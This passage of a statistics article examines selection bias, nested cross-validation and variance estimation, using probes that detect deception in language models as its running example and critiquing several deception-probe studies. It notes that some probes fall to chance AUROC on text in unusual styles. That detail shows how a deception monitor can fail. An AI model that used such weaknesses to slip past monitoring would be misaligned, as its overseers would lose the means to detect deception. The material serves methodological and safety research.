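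The formula also implies that the bias is larger in small studies, since σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test examples. Guan (2018), in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, proved that the bias shrinks at the same rate in large samples, as long as each candidate is either practically tied for best or clearly worse. One of Guan's simulations used 100 cases and 2,000 useless features, and only the regularisation strength was selected. The lowest cross-validated error still averaged 44.5%, although the true error was 50%.

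Reporting only the best result can hide the disadvantage of having little data. Boulesteix and Strobl repeated their analysis with the real labels on random subsets containing 60% to 95% of the samples. Any single classifier should get worse with fewer samples. But the lowest of the 124 error rates stayed at about 12% to 13% on the colon data, because the scores also became noisier, which pushed the lowest one further below the average. A small probe study that reports only its best result can therefore look as good as a large one.

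Readers can correct for selection bias only if they know how many options the researchers tried. Testing 32 layers, three ways of pooling tokens and five values of C makes 480 combinations, and papers often report only the one that scored best. Prompts and designs also count if the researchers dropped them after seeing their scores on the evaluation data.

Extra options can also lower the true performance of the probe a team selects. This may be why Kantamneni and colleagues' simulated practitioner did slightly worse when the options included SAE probes. Some SAE probes were probably selected by luck over a better method.

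### Unequal room to choose

When a team compares two pipelines, part of this bias may cancel. If selection raises A's score by 0.028 and B's by 0.028, the difference between them is right on average. The bias in the comparison is

(bias of B) − (bias of A),

which is zero only if both pipelines had the same opportunity to profit from luck.

Guan illustrates the problem with a method A that has one tuning parameter and a method B that has five. After tuning, A's validation error is 0.10 and B's is 0.06. B's true error may still be higher than A's, because B had many more settings to try.

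The formula for the best of many scores gives a rough estimate of this effect in the running example. If the team fixes pipeline A's layer in advance and tries pipeline B at all 32 layers, B will lead by about 0.028 on average when the two are equally good, which is more than the 0.02 gap the team hoped to interpret. Trying A at three layers reduces that lead to about 0.016. An ordinary significance test between each pipeline's best probe doesn't remove this bias, because the test assumes that the team chose both probes before looking at their scores.

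Feature sets also differ in how many inputs they have. SAEs with 131,072 latents are common, while the activation vector of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 entries. Suppose neither set contained any information about deception, and every input was an independent, normally distributed random number. Suppose also that a team uses all the roleplaying dialogues to pick the 16 inputs from each set that best separate the two classes.

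By chance alone, the 16 activations out of 8,192 that differ most between the classes would differ by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, and the top 16 of 131,072 SAE latents by 0.53. A probe that sums 16 independent inputs, each with the right sign, multiplies this separation, d, by √16 = 4. Its AUROC is Φ(4d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. This gives 0.89 for the activations and 0.93 for the latents.

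Cross-validating after the screening would give about the same two numbers, so the SAE would appear better by 0.04 even though both feature sets are noise. Real latents are sparse and correlated, so the exact figures would differ. If the team screens inside the training folds, the SAE loses this advantage. The large dictionary may even hurt, since more of the 16 selected latents will have separated the training dialogues by luck.

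In one brain imaging study, early screening reversed the order of two feature sets. Wen, Samper-González and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible evaluation of diffusion MRI features for automatic classification of patients*, used scans of 46 people with Alzheimer's disease and 46 healthy people. Diffusion MRI records how water moves through brain tissue. They compared mean diffusivity, which measures how freely the water moves, with fractional anisotropy, which measures how strongly its movement is concentrated along one direction. They trained a linear classifier on each set and repeatedly removed the voxels (small cubes of the image) that contributed least.

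| Where they removed voxels | Anisotropy | Diffusivity |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole dataset | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Inside the training data only | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The numbers are balanced accuracies. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that anisotropy was far better and detected the disease perfectly. In the second row, anisotropy scores slightly lower than diffusivity, but a difference of 0.02 on 92 people is too small to show that diffusivity is better. Each number is the best result from the 11 voxel counts that the researchers tried, so even those in the second row are probably a little too high. Overall, Wen and colleagues estimate that early screening inflated balanced accuracy by 5% to 40%. Of the 34 earlier papers they reviewed on this task, 15 either screened in this way or did not make clear how they screened.

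Both feature sets covered the same voxels, so the two pipelines had the same number of inputs to choose from. Early screening still raised the score by 0.25 for anisotropy but by only 0.05 for diffusivity. With a simpler method that tested each voxel separately, early screening raised both scores by 0.06. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when both pipelines have the same number of inputs, because the bias also depends on how noisy and correlated the features are and how aggressively the selection method searches them.

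Effort can be just as unequal. Researchers who propose a new feature set usually spend much more time adjusting it than they spend on the baseline. If they watch the evaluation score while adjusting it, each change they keep adds to the bias in its favor.

### Luck and real differences in a deception study

The study by Natarajan and colleagues shows how hard it can be to separate selection luck from a real effect. Their baseline probe, trained with Apollo's pair of honest and deceptive instructions, had an average AUROC of 0.689 over the ten deception datasets. The best general probe averaged 0.721, and the best probe for each dataset averaged 0.797, which are gains of 0.032 and 0.108 over the baseline.

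To choose the general probe, they set aside 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses from each of three datasets, picked the probe with the best average score on these 150 responses, and did not use the responses again. To get the higher average, they trained 16 specialised probes, each with instructions for one type of deception, such as white lies, bluffing or concealment. For each dataset, they scored all 16 on the evaluation data and reported the highest score.

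The gain of 0.032 is free of selection bias because none of the responses used to choose the probe were used to score it. The gain of 0.108 is affected by selection bias, and Natarajan and colleagues describe it as a ceiling obtained after the fact. It also comes from choosing among many more options, since picking one of 16 probes separately for each of ten datasets allows 16¹⁰ (about a trillion) combinations, while the general probe had to be the same for every dataset.

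The formula for the best of many scores gives a rough limit on how much of the 0.108 gain could come from luck. Several of the datasets have about 200 responses, which gives an AUROC a standard error of about 0.04 when the probe is mediocre. For 16 options, c_m is 1.77. If the errors of different probes have a correlation of 0.5, luck can add at most 1.77 × 0.04 × √0.5, or 0.05. If they are uncorrelated, it can add up to 0.07. The actual correlation between errors is unknown, but the probes' scores have correlations of about 0.85 and 0.53 within the two largest groups of similar probes. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but it could explain a substantial part.

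The gains vary widely between datasets. On a dataset where the model is under pressure to misstate facts it knows, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, far more than luck could explain. But the baseline was worse than chance on this dataset, so random guessing would have raised the AUROC by 0.126. The average gain on the other nine datasets is 0.084. On a disinformation dataset with only 31 honest responses, the AUROC rose by 0.059, from 0.842 to 0.901. At a correlation of 0.5, luck could account for about 0.04 of that gain.

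Natarajan and colleagues also split each dataset in half at random, picked the best specialised probe on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other, repeating this ten times per dataset. The chosen probe came first on the other half in 45% of cases and was among the top three in 67%. If all 16 were equally good, it would come first in about 6% of cases and in the top three in 19%. The differences between the probes are therefore partly real, but the consistency of the rankings varied by dataset. On a dataset where the model had instructions to lie, the same probe came first every time, while on one about doubling down on a lie, the correlation between the two halves' rankings was only 0.20.

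Luck does not necessarily account for the remaining 55%, because six of the 16 probes give nearly interchangeable scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, and replacing one of them with another at the top loses hardly any AUROC. The size of that loss matters, but the check reports only ranks. Guan's method could have measured the loss using the same split. A team picks the winner on one half, records how far its AUROC falls on the other half, averages this fall over both directions and many splits, and divides by √2, because the bias on the full dataset is smaller than on half of it by about that factor. Subtracting the result from 0.108 would estimate the real gain.

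A real difference between datasets might also have little to do with the type of deception, since the datasets differ in topic, length and style too. To test this, the researchers generated 16 new datasets, each containing one known type of deception. The probe trained for that type beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with 3 expected from random ranking. This is decent evidence that matching a probe to a type of deception helps. It does not fully support their claim that anyone who knows the type in advance can reach the ceiling, because at least three other probes did better than the matched one on the other 8 datasets.

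The general probe may also have had an unfair disadvantage. Five of the ten evaluation datasets come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, but none of the 150 responses used to choose the general probe came from it. A sample from all ten datasets might have produced a better general probe and narrowed the gap between 0.721 and 0.797. A fairer comparison would apply both selection rules to the same half of every dataset and score the selected probes on the other half.

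## Nested validation

Choosing a probe on half of the data and scoring it on the other half removes selection bias, but leaves only half of the data for each job. Nested validation rotates the data between the two jobs, so that every example is eventually used to test a probe that was chosen without it. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone had earlier called the same procedure the "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". Bates and colleagues use the same name, nested validation, for a different method that produces confidence intervals.

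### The procedure

Suppose pipeline B in the running example can use any of ten layers, keep either 16 or 128 SAE latents, and take one of four values of C. That makes 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 settings. The team also has a separate set of ordinary, harmless responses for setting the threshold.

1. List the 80 settings and write down the rule for choosing among them, including how to break ties.
2. Split the 287 dialogues into five outer folds with the same mix of honest and deceptive dialogues.
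3. Put one outer fold away. Split the remaining 230 or so dialogues into five inner folds of about 46.
4. For each setting, hold out one inner fold at a time. On the other four inner folds, rank the latents by the difference between their class averages, keep the top 16 or 128, and fit the logistic regression. Compute the AUROC on the held-out inner fold.
5. Average the five inner AUROCs of each setting and take the setting with the highest average.
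6. Refit that setting on all 230 dialogues, ranking the latents afresh. Run the new probe on the harmless responses and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed.
7. Score the outer fold once with this probe and threshold. Record the AUROC, the detection rate and the winning setting.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for the other four outer folds, and average the scores.
9. To get a probe for deployment, run steps 3 to 6 on all 287 dialogues, with no outer fold put away.

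With K outer folds, J inner folds and m settings, the score takes K × (J × m + 1) fits, here 5 × (5 × 80 + 1) = 2,005. The deployed probe takes another 401, for a total of 2,406. Ordinary cross-validation of the same 80 settings, plus a final refit, takes 401. Needing six times as many fits can rule out nesting for large neural networks, but it is a weak reason to skip nesting for linear probes. Most of the compute goes into running the language model to get the activations, which the team does only once. Fitting a logistic regression to 128 latents and 230 dialogues usually takes a fraction of a second.

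Step 4 is the easiest one to get wrong. If the team ranked the latents once on all 230 dialogues before running the inner folds, the inner validation data would leak into the ranking. This would inflate all the inner AUROCs, especially for the settings that gain most from the leak, and the team would choose poor settings. The outer score would still accurately measure how those settings perform, because the outer fold had no influence on the ranking.

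### What the score describes

The outer average estimates how well the whole selection procedure performs when given about 230 dialogues. This is the quantity in claim 2, with steps 3 to 6 counted as part of the pipeline.

The five outer folds can therefore produce five different probes. Suppose the results look like this:

| Outer fold | Layer | Latents | C | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
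| 2 | 15 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 14 | 128 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 27 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 15 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

The team can report an AUROC of 0.90 for its procedure, but not for a probe that uses 16 latents at layer 14, because only one of the five probes fits that description. If step 9 selects layer 14, 0.90 is still the best available estimate for the deployed probe, but it is an estimate for a probe chosen by the procedure.

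The team should also report how often each layer, latent and value of C was selected, so that readers can judge how stable the choice was. Here the procedure picked layer 14 or 15 in four of the five folds. Adjacent layers hold nearly the same information, so switching between these two is harmless. The procedure picked layer 27 in the remaining fold, and the team should check how far behind layer 14 was there. A difference of 0.001 in the inner scores would be too small to distinguish the two layers.

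Selection frequencies overstate how stable the selected latents are, because any two outer training sets share three of their four folds, or 75% of their dialogues. If all 131,072 latents of an SAE were independent noise and the team kept the top 16 in each outer fold, about 2 of those 16 would still be selected in any other given fold, whereas selections from two separate datasets would almost never share even one. The team can get a realistic baseline by shuffling the labels, rerunning the entire procedure and counting how often the same latents recur. It should also repeat the outer split with different random folds, since a frequency out of five is very coarse.

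A latent can also have a low selection frequency because another latent responds to the same concept. Each may then be selected in about half of the runs, and both will look unreliable even though the concept matters in every run.

### How much damage tuning can do

In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) measured the bias that comes from tuning alone. They simulated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features unrelated to the class. On each dataset they tuned a classifier by cross-validation and kept the lowest error.

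One of Varma and Simon's classifiers was a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. They selected its three features afresh for every held-out sample, so no information leaked from early screening. They tuned only two numbers, which set the penalty on errors and the shape of the boundary. The lowest cross-validated error still fell below 30% on 38% of the datasets, although the true error was 50%. With shrunken centroids, a simpler method with one tuning parameter, it fell below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets. Forty independent coin flips would give an error below 30% about 0.3% of the time. Cross-validated errors vary somewhat more than coin flips do, but the extra variation is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

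When Varma and Simon moved the tuning into an inner loop, the estimated error came very close to the error on independent test data, both for the useless features and for datasets in which 10 of the 6,000 features differed between the classes. All of their datasets had 40 samples, but *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports noise simulations at several sample sizes, in which both nested validation and a simple train/test split gave chance-level results at every size.

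Tuning can also make the classifier worse. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) drew 1,000 training sets of 64 examples from a known distribution with two features. On each set they fitted a nonlinear classifier and adjusted its settings step by step to lower its four-fold cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but the true error, on average, fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because the later adjustments only fitted quirks of the 64 examples.

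Nested validation doesn't prevent over-tuning, but the outer score reflects the resulting loss in performance, so a pipeline that over-tunes will score lower than one that stops early. To reduce the loss, a team can offer the inner loop fewer settings or make the inner scores less noisy, for instance by averaging over several random inner splits. Cawley and Talbot argue that when a score is used to choose between settings, low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias. If every setting's score is too high by 0.05, the best setting still ranks first, but noise can put a worse setting ahead of it even when the scores are unbiased.

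They also found that the effects of over-tuning are often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. They advise comparing algorithms together with their tuning procedures, and repeating the tuning for each new training sample. The advice also applies to feature sets, since comparing them always means comparing pipelines.

### The case against nesting

Wainer and Cawley (2018) reached a more relaxed conclusion in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. They compared nesting with what they call flat cross-validation, in which a single loop both tunes each algorithm and produces the score used to choose between algorithms. They accept that the flat score is too high, but argue that this doesn't matter for choosing an algorithm, provided that the score is too high by about the same amount for every candidate.

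One study compared nested and flat cross-validation using 12 classification algorithms on 115 real datasets. The study split each dataset in half six times, used each method to pick an algorithm on one half, and measured the accuracy of the two picks on the other half. Usually the two methods picked the same algorithm or two that performed almost equally well. Nesting also doesn't change the chosen algorithm's settings, because the final tuning uses all the available data either way.

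This is good evidence for a practitioner who wants a decent classifier and has little computing time, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to interpret a gap of 0.02. Wainer and Cawley judged a loss of accuracy irrelevant if it was smaller than the typical error of the nested estimate. Half of a dataset the size of the roleplaying set is about 144 dialogues, and an accuracy of 80% measured on those has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. By this criterion, a loss of two or three points could easily count as irrelevant.

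Their conclusion also applies only to algorithms with few settings to tune, as they point out. In comparisons of feature sets, one pipeline often has many. Suppose pipeline B chooses among its 80 settings, while pipeline A stays at one layer and tunes only the four values of C. With a standard error of 0.03 and a correlation of 0.8 between settings, the formula for the best of many scores puts B's flat score 0.019 above A's when the two pipelines are equally good. Flat cross-validation would then tend to choose the wrong pipeline as well as overstate its performance.

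A team that only needs to choose a pipeline to deploy can use the flat method when its candidates have similar numbers of settings, but a published AUROC must come from data that did not influence the choice. Nesting the tuning of A and B separately isn't quite enough if the team then reports the score of whichever pipeline did better, because picking the better of two outer scores adds a bias of up to about 0.008 under the same assumptions. The team can avoid this bias by treating "A or B" as one more setting in the inner loop, or by reporting both scores whatever the result.

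### Cheaper ways to get an honest score

The simplest alternative is to split the data once into training, validation and test sets. The team fits a model with each setting on the training set, picks the best one on the validation set and scores it once on the test set. With 80 settings this takes 80 fits, plus one more if the team refits the best model on the combined training and validation data. This approach works well with thousands of examples.

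With 287 dialogues, a 60/20/20 split leaves about 17 honest and 41 deceptive dialogues for testing. For an AUROC near 0.90, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.04, twice the 0.02 gap that the team hopes to detect. The validation set is just as small, so any choice made on it is noisy too. A team that tries a second random split because it dislikes the first result is selecting again, this time among splits.

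Another option is to correct the score from ordinary cross-validation. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis proposed a method for this in 2018, called BBC-CV (bootstrap bias corrected cross-validation). The team cross-validates all 80 settings once and stores the predictions in a table with 287 rows, one per dialogue, and 80 columns, one per setting. Each entry comes from a probe that did not train on that dialogue. The correction then works as follows:

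1. Draw 287 rows at random with replacement.
2. Compute the AUROC of every column on the drawn rows and pick the best column.
3. Compute the AUROC of that column on the rows left out of the draw.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and average the AUROCs from step 3.

Each draw leaves out about 37% of the rows, here about 105 dialogues. Those dialogues don't affect which column is selected in that draw, so the average isn't inflated by picking the best of 80. The correction requires no further training, so the total stays at 401 fits, including the deployed probe.

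BBC-CV corrects only for the choice between columns. If the team ranked the latents on all 287 dialogues before cross-validation, every column contains the same leak and the bootstrap can't remove it. Each draw also contains only about 182 distinct dialogues, so the selection is somewhat noisier than on the full set, and the corrected score may be slightly too low. AUROC has its own problem, because the rows come from five different probes, one per fold, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Computing the AUROC within each fold and averaging avoids this, but each fold contains very few honest dialogues.

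### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues used the three-way split to simulate a practitioner choosing a method. For each dataset, they selected the method with the highest validation AUROC, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. The difference between the two test AUROCs measures the value of having SAE probes as an option.

The toolkit without SAEs had five methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, each with ten settings. The researchers then added six SAE probes, in three sizes with 16 or 128 latents each. If all eleven options had been equally good and their errors independent, SAE probes would have won on about 62 of the 113 datasets. With up to 1,024 examples for training and validation, they won on only 14.

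The researchers made the final choice without using test scores, but they used them for some earlier choices. They trained probes on all the available SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B and compared their average test AUROCs. SAEs that leave more latents non-zero did better, so they kept only the SAE with the most non-zero latents at each size. They acknowledge this as a slight leak of test data. The leak favours the SAE probes, which still did not help, so correcting it could only strengthen the negative result. Its effect is probably tiny too, because each average covered 113 datasets with a mean of 1,945 test examples, so chance would have little influence on the averages.

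Two other choices may have worked against SAEs. The researchers used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, but they do not state which split showed this. An SAE probe might do better at a different layer. They also stopped at 128 latents, although they had tried up to 512 and test AUROC rose with the number of latents on almost all datasets. The study is therefore strong evidence about these SAE probes at this layer, but weaker evidence about SAE probes in general. A replication on Llama 3.1 8B, at the layer that suited the baselines in that model, also found no benefit from SAE probes.

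With very few training examples, the selection rule chose SAE probes much more often because most methods had a perfect validation AUROC and the researchers had decided to break ties in favour of SAE probes. This higher frequency is therefore not evidence that SAE probes suit small datasets.

Nested validation cannot reveal that a comparison lacks a strong baseline, and a further experiment shows how much that omission can matter. On a random subset of 60 datasets, max-pooled SAE probes beat baselines that read only the last token 19.6% of the time. The researchers then added a baseline probe that learns how much weight to put on each token, and used validation scores to choose between single-token and many-token versions of both the SAE probes and the baselines. The SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

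### A nested check that could not find the bias

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of 11 language models to tell whether an answer to a factual question is correct. They compressed the activations with partial least squares (PLS), which finds the few directions in activation space that vary most closely with the labels, and then fitted a probe to those directions. To test whether their choices had inflated the scores, they compared nested with ordinary cross-validation on two models.

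| Model | Nested | Ordinary | Ordinary − nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.910 | +0.005 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 | 0.761 | −0.026 |

The paper concludes that selection does not inflate its AUROCs. However, the ordinary arm always used eight dimensions, so it had no selection bias to detect. The nested arm chose among ten values from 1 to 16 in its inner loop. The difference between the columns therefore mainly shows whether choosing the dimension beats fixing it at eight, and for GPT-2-Large it apparently does.

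A proper check would give both arms the same ten options and report the highest ordinary score. Another table in the study allows a rough version of this check. With five dimensions instead of eight, the ordinary AUROC is 0.916 for Qwen2-7B and 0.786 for GPT-2-Large. The highest of the ten ordinary scores for each model must be at least that high, so the apparent bias is at least 0.011 for Qwen2-7B and at least −0.002 for GPT-2-Large. These estimates are noisy because the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 across folds. They are consistent with the small bias one would expect from ten similar options and 817 questions, but they don't support the claim that there is no bias.

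The check also covered less than the study's main text describes. The main text mentions an inner loop that selects both layer and dimension, but the appendix lists only dimensions. The main results use the best of up to 48 layers for each model, and the check can't show how much bias that choice added. A bias of about 0.01 would hardly affect the study's finding that probes reach AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, but it would matter when comparing two probes that differ by 0.01.

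### Tuning inside the loop, layer outside

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* divided its data into training, validation and test sets and tuned C for each layer by three-fold cross-validation within the training set, so the test set had no influence on C. The test set may have influenced the choice of layer, however. The study fitted a probe at every layer, excluded the first 30% of layers and reported the best of the rest, but it does not state whether that layer was best on the validation or the test set.

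Picking the best layer on the test set makes almost no difference on the main benchmark, because every layer beyond the first 30% had an AUROC above 0.996 and the choice could add at most 0.004. The scores are also too close to help much in choosing a layer. Across resamples of the data, the 95% interval for the best layer in Gemma 3 27B ran from layer 9 to layer 61, out of 62.

The choice of layer may have mattered far more on new kinds of text. The study tested the probes on answers in eight styles, such as pirate speech or sarcasm. A probe at layer 27 of the largest model averaged an AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. In a later experiment, the study selected layer 34 instead and trained another probe on the same kind of plain text, which averaged 0.918 over the eight styles. The paper attributes the difference to the layer, but that may not be the full explanation. The average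 for the 4-billion-parameter model also rose, from 0.759 to 0.910, and the paper mentions no change of layer there. Either way, a layer chosen almost arbitrarily from a plateau is a poor basis for the study's initial finding that probes on larger models are more fragile.

Nesting the layer choice would have revealed this instability by showing how often each layer was selected. It would not have helped the study choose a better layer, because layers that score the same on plain text can still differ on pirate speech. To help with that choice, the inner loop would need to score each layer on a style absent from its training data.

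### What nesting cannot repair

The inner loop has less data than any other part of the procedure. Suppose a team has 84 honest dialogues and 20 deceptive ones. Each outer training set contains 16 deceptive dialogues, and each inner fold has three or four. Even after averaging over the inner folds, an AUROC near 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the scores of two settings have a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a standard error of about 0.034. A setting that is truly better by 0.02 would then score below a single alternative more than a quarter of the time, and it would rarely score above all of 79 alternatives.

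The outer score is still unbiased in this situation, but it measures a procedure that selects settings almost at random. The team may well get a better probe by fixing the layer and the number of latents in advance, perhaps from an earlier study on other data. It could then use its few deceptive dialogues for fitting and testing. If it keeps an inner loop, comparing a handful of clearly different settings is more sensible than comparing 80 similar ones.

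Nesting also can't correct for choices the team made before the first split, such as rewriting its prompts after seeing scores on the roleplaying set. As *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains, resampling can't measure the effect of a selection step outside it. Nesting doesn't help either if two versions of the same scenario end up on opposite sides of an outer split. The team has to keep these versions together in the outer folds to avoid an inflated score, and in the inner folds to choose well.

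Finally, all the folds come from the same sample, so a nested score doesn't measure performance on different data. When Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of their training labels, the validation labels were corrupted too, so they compared two fixed probes on clean test data instead of choosing methods by validation score. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on one question-answering dataset had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others, which a nested score of 0.905 from a single dataset would not have revealed.

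## Why cross-validation folds are not independent

Nested validation removes selection bias, but a team also needs a standard error before it can interpret a gap of 0.02 between pipelines A and B. Treating the folds as separate experiments and computing the standard error from the spread of their scores usually gives a value that is too small, because the folds' training sets share most of their data.

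In ten-fold cross-validation, each probe trains on nine of the ten folds. Any two training sets have eight folds in common, so they share 8/9 (89%) of their examples. With K folds, the share is (K − 2)/(K − 1), which is 75% for five folds and nearly 100% for leave-one-out. On the roleplaying set, each training set would contain about 258 dialogues, and any two would share about 230. If those 230 include some unusually misleading dialogues, both probes will perform worse.

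In ten-fold cross-validation, each dialogue used to test one probe is also used to train the other nine, so the errors on different folds are dependent. This is true even with two folds, where the training sets share no examples, because each half of the data is used to train one probe and test the other.

### Three parts of the variance

*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) analyzes how this dependence affects the variance of a cross-validated score. Here e_i is the error on example i made by the probe trained without that example, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. When two pipelines A and B are compared, e_i is A's error minus B's on the same example. The cross-validated score is the average of the n errors, and each of the K folds contains m = n/K examples.

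The variance of an average of n numbers is the sum of the covariances over all n² ordered pairs, divided by n². Here the pairs fall into three groups:

- n pairs match an example with itself, and their covariance is σ², the variance of a single error.
- n(m − 1) pairs match two examples in the same fold. Their covariance is ω, which arises because the same probe scores both.
- n(n − m) pairs match examples in different folds. Their covariance is γ, which arises because the training sets overlap and each example helps to train the probe that scores the other.

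All the pairs within a group have the same covariance, because the examples come independently from one population and the order of the training data does not affect the probe. Adding up the groups gives

Var(score) = σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n) ω + ((n − m)/n) γ.

With 287 dialogues and five folds, the weights on σ², ω and γ are about 0.0035, 0.20 and 0.80, so even tiny covariances matter. The usual formula for the variance is s²/n, where s² is the sample variance of the n errors. On average, it underestimates the true variance by exactly the average covariance between the errors on two different examples. If the correlation between these errors averages just 0.0035, the true variance is about twice what the formula gives.

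Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three parts of the variance in simulations of ten-fold cross-validation, using ordinary least squares with 30 inputs. In small samples, γ contributed a large share. In large samples, nearly all the variance came from σ², because the fitted models hardly differed between training sets. When 5% of the examples were outliers, γ and σ² contributed similar amounts even with 20 training examples per input. A probe with several thousand inputs and 230 training dialogues has far fewer examples per input, although regularisation makes it more stable than that ratio suggests.

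### Why no unbiased estimate exists

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no function of the errors from a single run gives the right variance on average for every possible distribution. This includes any function that estimates σ², ω and γ from a team's 287 errors and puts them into the formula.

They first show that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of squares and products of the errors. Let μ be the expected error. The average value of a squared error is σ² + μ². For the product of two errors it is ω + μ² within a fold and γ + μ² between folds. If the three kinds of term have total weights a, b and c, the estimator's average value is

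a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²).

Matching the true variance requires a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n and c = (n − m)/n. These weights add up to 1, but the μ² terms cancel only if a + b + c = 0, so no choice of weights meets both conditions.

The estimator fails because it can't separate μ from luck that affects every error. If the 287 dialogues happen to be easy, all the errors tend to be low together. The differences between the errors don't show this shift, and the team has only one overall average, so it can't measure how much that average varies. Reshuffling the same dialogues into new folds doesn't help, since they are still unusually easy.

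### What repetition adds

Researchers often repeat cross-validation with new random splits and average the results. This reduces the noise from the split but adds no new dialogues. If they then run an ordinary t-test on all the scores, the t-statistic grows with the number of splits.

Suppose a team trains pipelines A and B on a random 80% of the dialogues, tests them on the other 20%, and repeats this J times. The gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.03 in each split, and the gaps from any two splits have a correlation of 0.2. That is roughly the correlation to expect if the only luck is in which dialogues end up in the test set, since a test set shares on average 20% of its dialogues with any other. The standard error of the average gap is then

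0.03 × √(0.2 + 0.8/J).

A naive t-test, which treats the splits as independent, computes its standard error from the spread of the J gaps. The shared luck moves all the gaps together without adding to their spread, so the t-test's standard error is typically 0.03 × √(0.8/J). The table shows both standard errors, the t-statistic for an observed gap of 0.02, and how often the naive test would report a difference between two equally good pipelines, assuming normally distributed gaps.

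| Random splits | Actual standard error | Naive standard error | Naive t | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0180 | 0.0120 | 1.7 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.0159 | 0.0085 | 2.4 | 26% |
| 50 | 0.0139 | 0.0038 | 5.3 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.0137 | 0.0027 | 7.5 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.0134 | 0.0008 | 23.6 | 90% |

The actual standard error never falls below 0.0134, however many splits the team runs, so a gap of 0.02 is at most 1.5 standard errors from zero and is never significant. With the naive test, the team could make almost any gap significant by running enough splits. The corrected t-test, which the next section covers, accounts for the correlation in the standard error.

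O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, give an exact formula for repeated K-fold cross-validation. With R repeats,

Var(score) = (variance from sampling the examples) + (split noise of one run)/R.

Repetition shrinks only the second term, which is often already small for K-fold cross-validation. K-fold tests on every example exactly once, whereas independent random splits test on some examples several times and others never. According to O'Connell and Speiser's formulas, if the choice of training examples has little effect on performance, five random 80/20 splits have about 1.8 times the variance of five-fold cross-validation, although both methods need five fits.

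Their simplest example shows how little split noise there can be. The model ignores its inputs, always predicts the share of deceptive dialogues in its training data, and is scored by squared error. For five folds and the class sizes of the roleplaying set, the formulas give a split noise of about 1% of the total variance, so even a thousand repeats would barely reduce the variance. A real probe has more split noise, especially when its predictions depend on a few training examples.

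AUROC is also a partial exception, because it compares pairs of dialogues. If the team computes it within each fold, five-fold cross-validation uses only the pairs that share a fold, about 3,400 of the 17,052 in the roleplaying set. Ten folds use about 1,700. Repeating cross-validation with new folds adds new pairs, so repetition is more useful for AUROC than for accuracy.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, are more enthusiastic about repetition and advise researchers to "split repeatedly". They measured the sample gain, which is how many times larger the test set of a single split would have to be to match the precision of many splits. In their main simulation, they trained each algorithm on 1,000 examples, used 20% of the data as the test set, and ran 200 random splits on each of 1,000 simulated datasets.

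| Algorithm | Sample gain after 200 splits |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4.8 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 10 |
| Ridge regression on random features | 15 |

Testing on all the data instead of a fifth of it should give a gain of 5. Ridge regression, the closest of the four to a regularised linear probe, gained almost exactly that, so splitting further would add very little.

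The random-feature model draws new features for every fit, and two fits often make different errors on the same example. Averaging over many fits cancels some of those differences. Eve and colleagues' approximate formula implies that a gain of 15 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 between the losses of two fits on the same examples. Repetition also produced gains of up to about 11 after 20 splits for the neural networks they trained on medical images and Yelp reviews.

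These gains overstate the benefit for claim 2, which is about average performance over training sets. Eve and colleagues subtract each fitted model's true error before measuring the noise, which removes the variation caused by some training sets producing better models than others. A gain of 15 therefore doesn't mean that the variance of the cross-validated score itself falls by a factor of 15.

They also found that repetition can correct a misleading ranking. On the Yelp reviews, with 3,000 training examples, the language model XLM-RoBERTa usually did better than BERT but sometimes failed to learn, so BERT's average score was slightly higher. A single split ranked the averages correctly in 24% of 50 runs, and 20 splits did so in 56%, which is still not much better than chance. Significance tests within a single run detected real differences far less often than the rankings did, and adding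 splits didn't help the tests at these sample sizes.

### When the usual interval works

The impossibility theorem covers every distribution. The usual confidence interval is the cross-validated score plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that this interval becomes accurate in large samples if the learning algorithm is stable.

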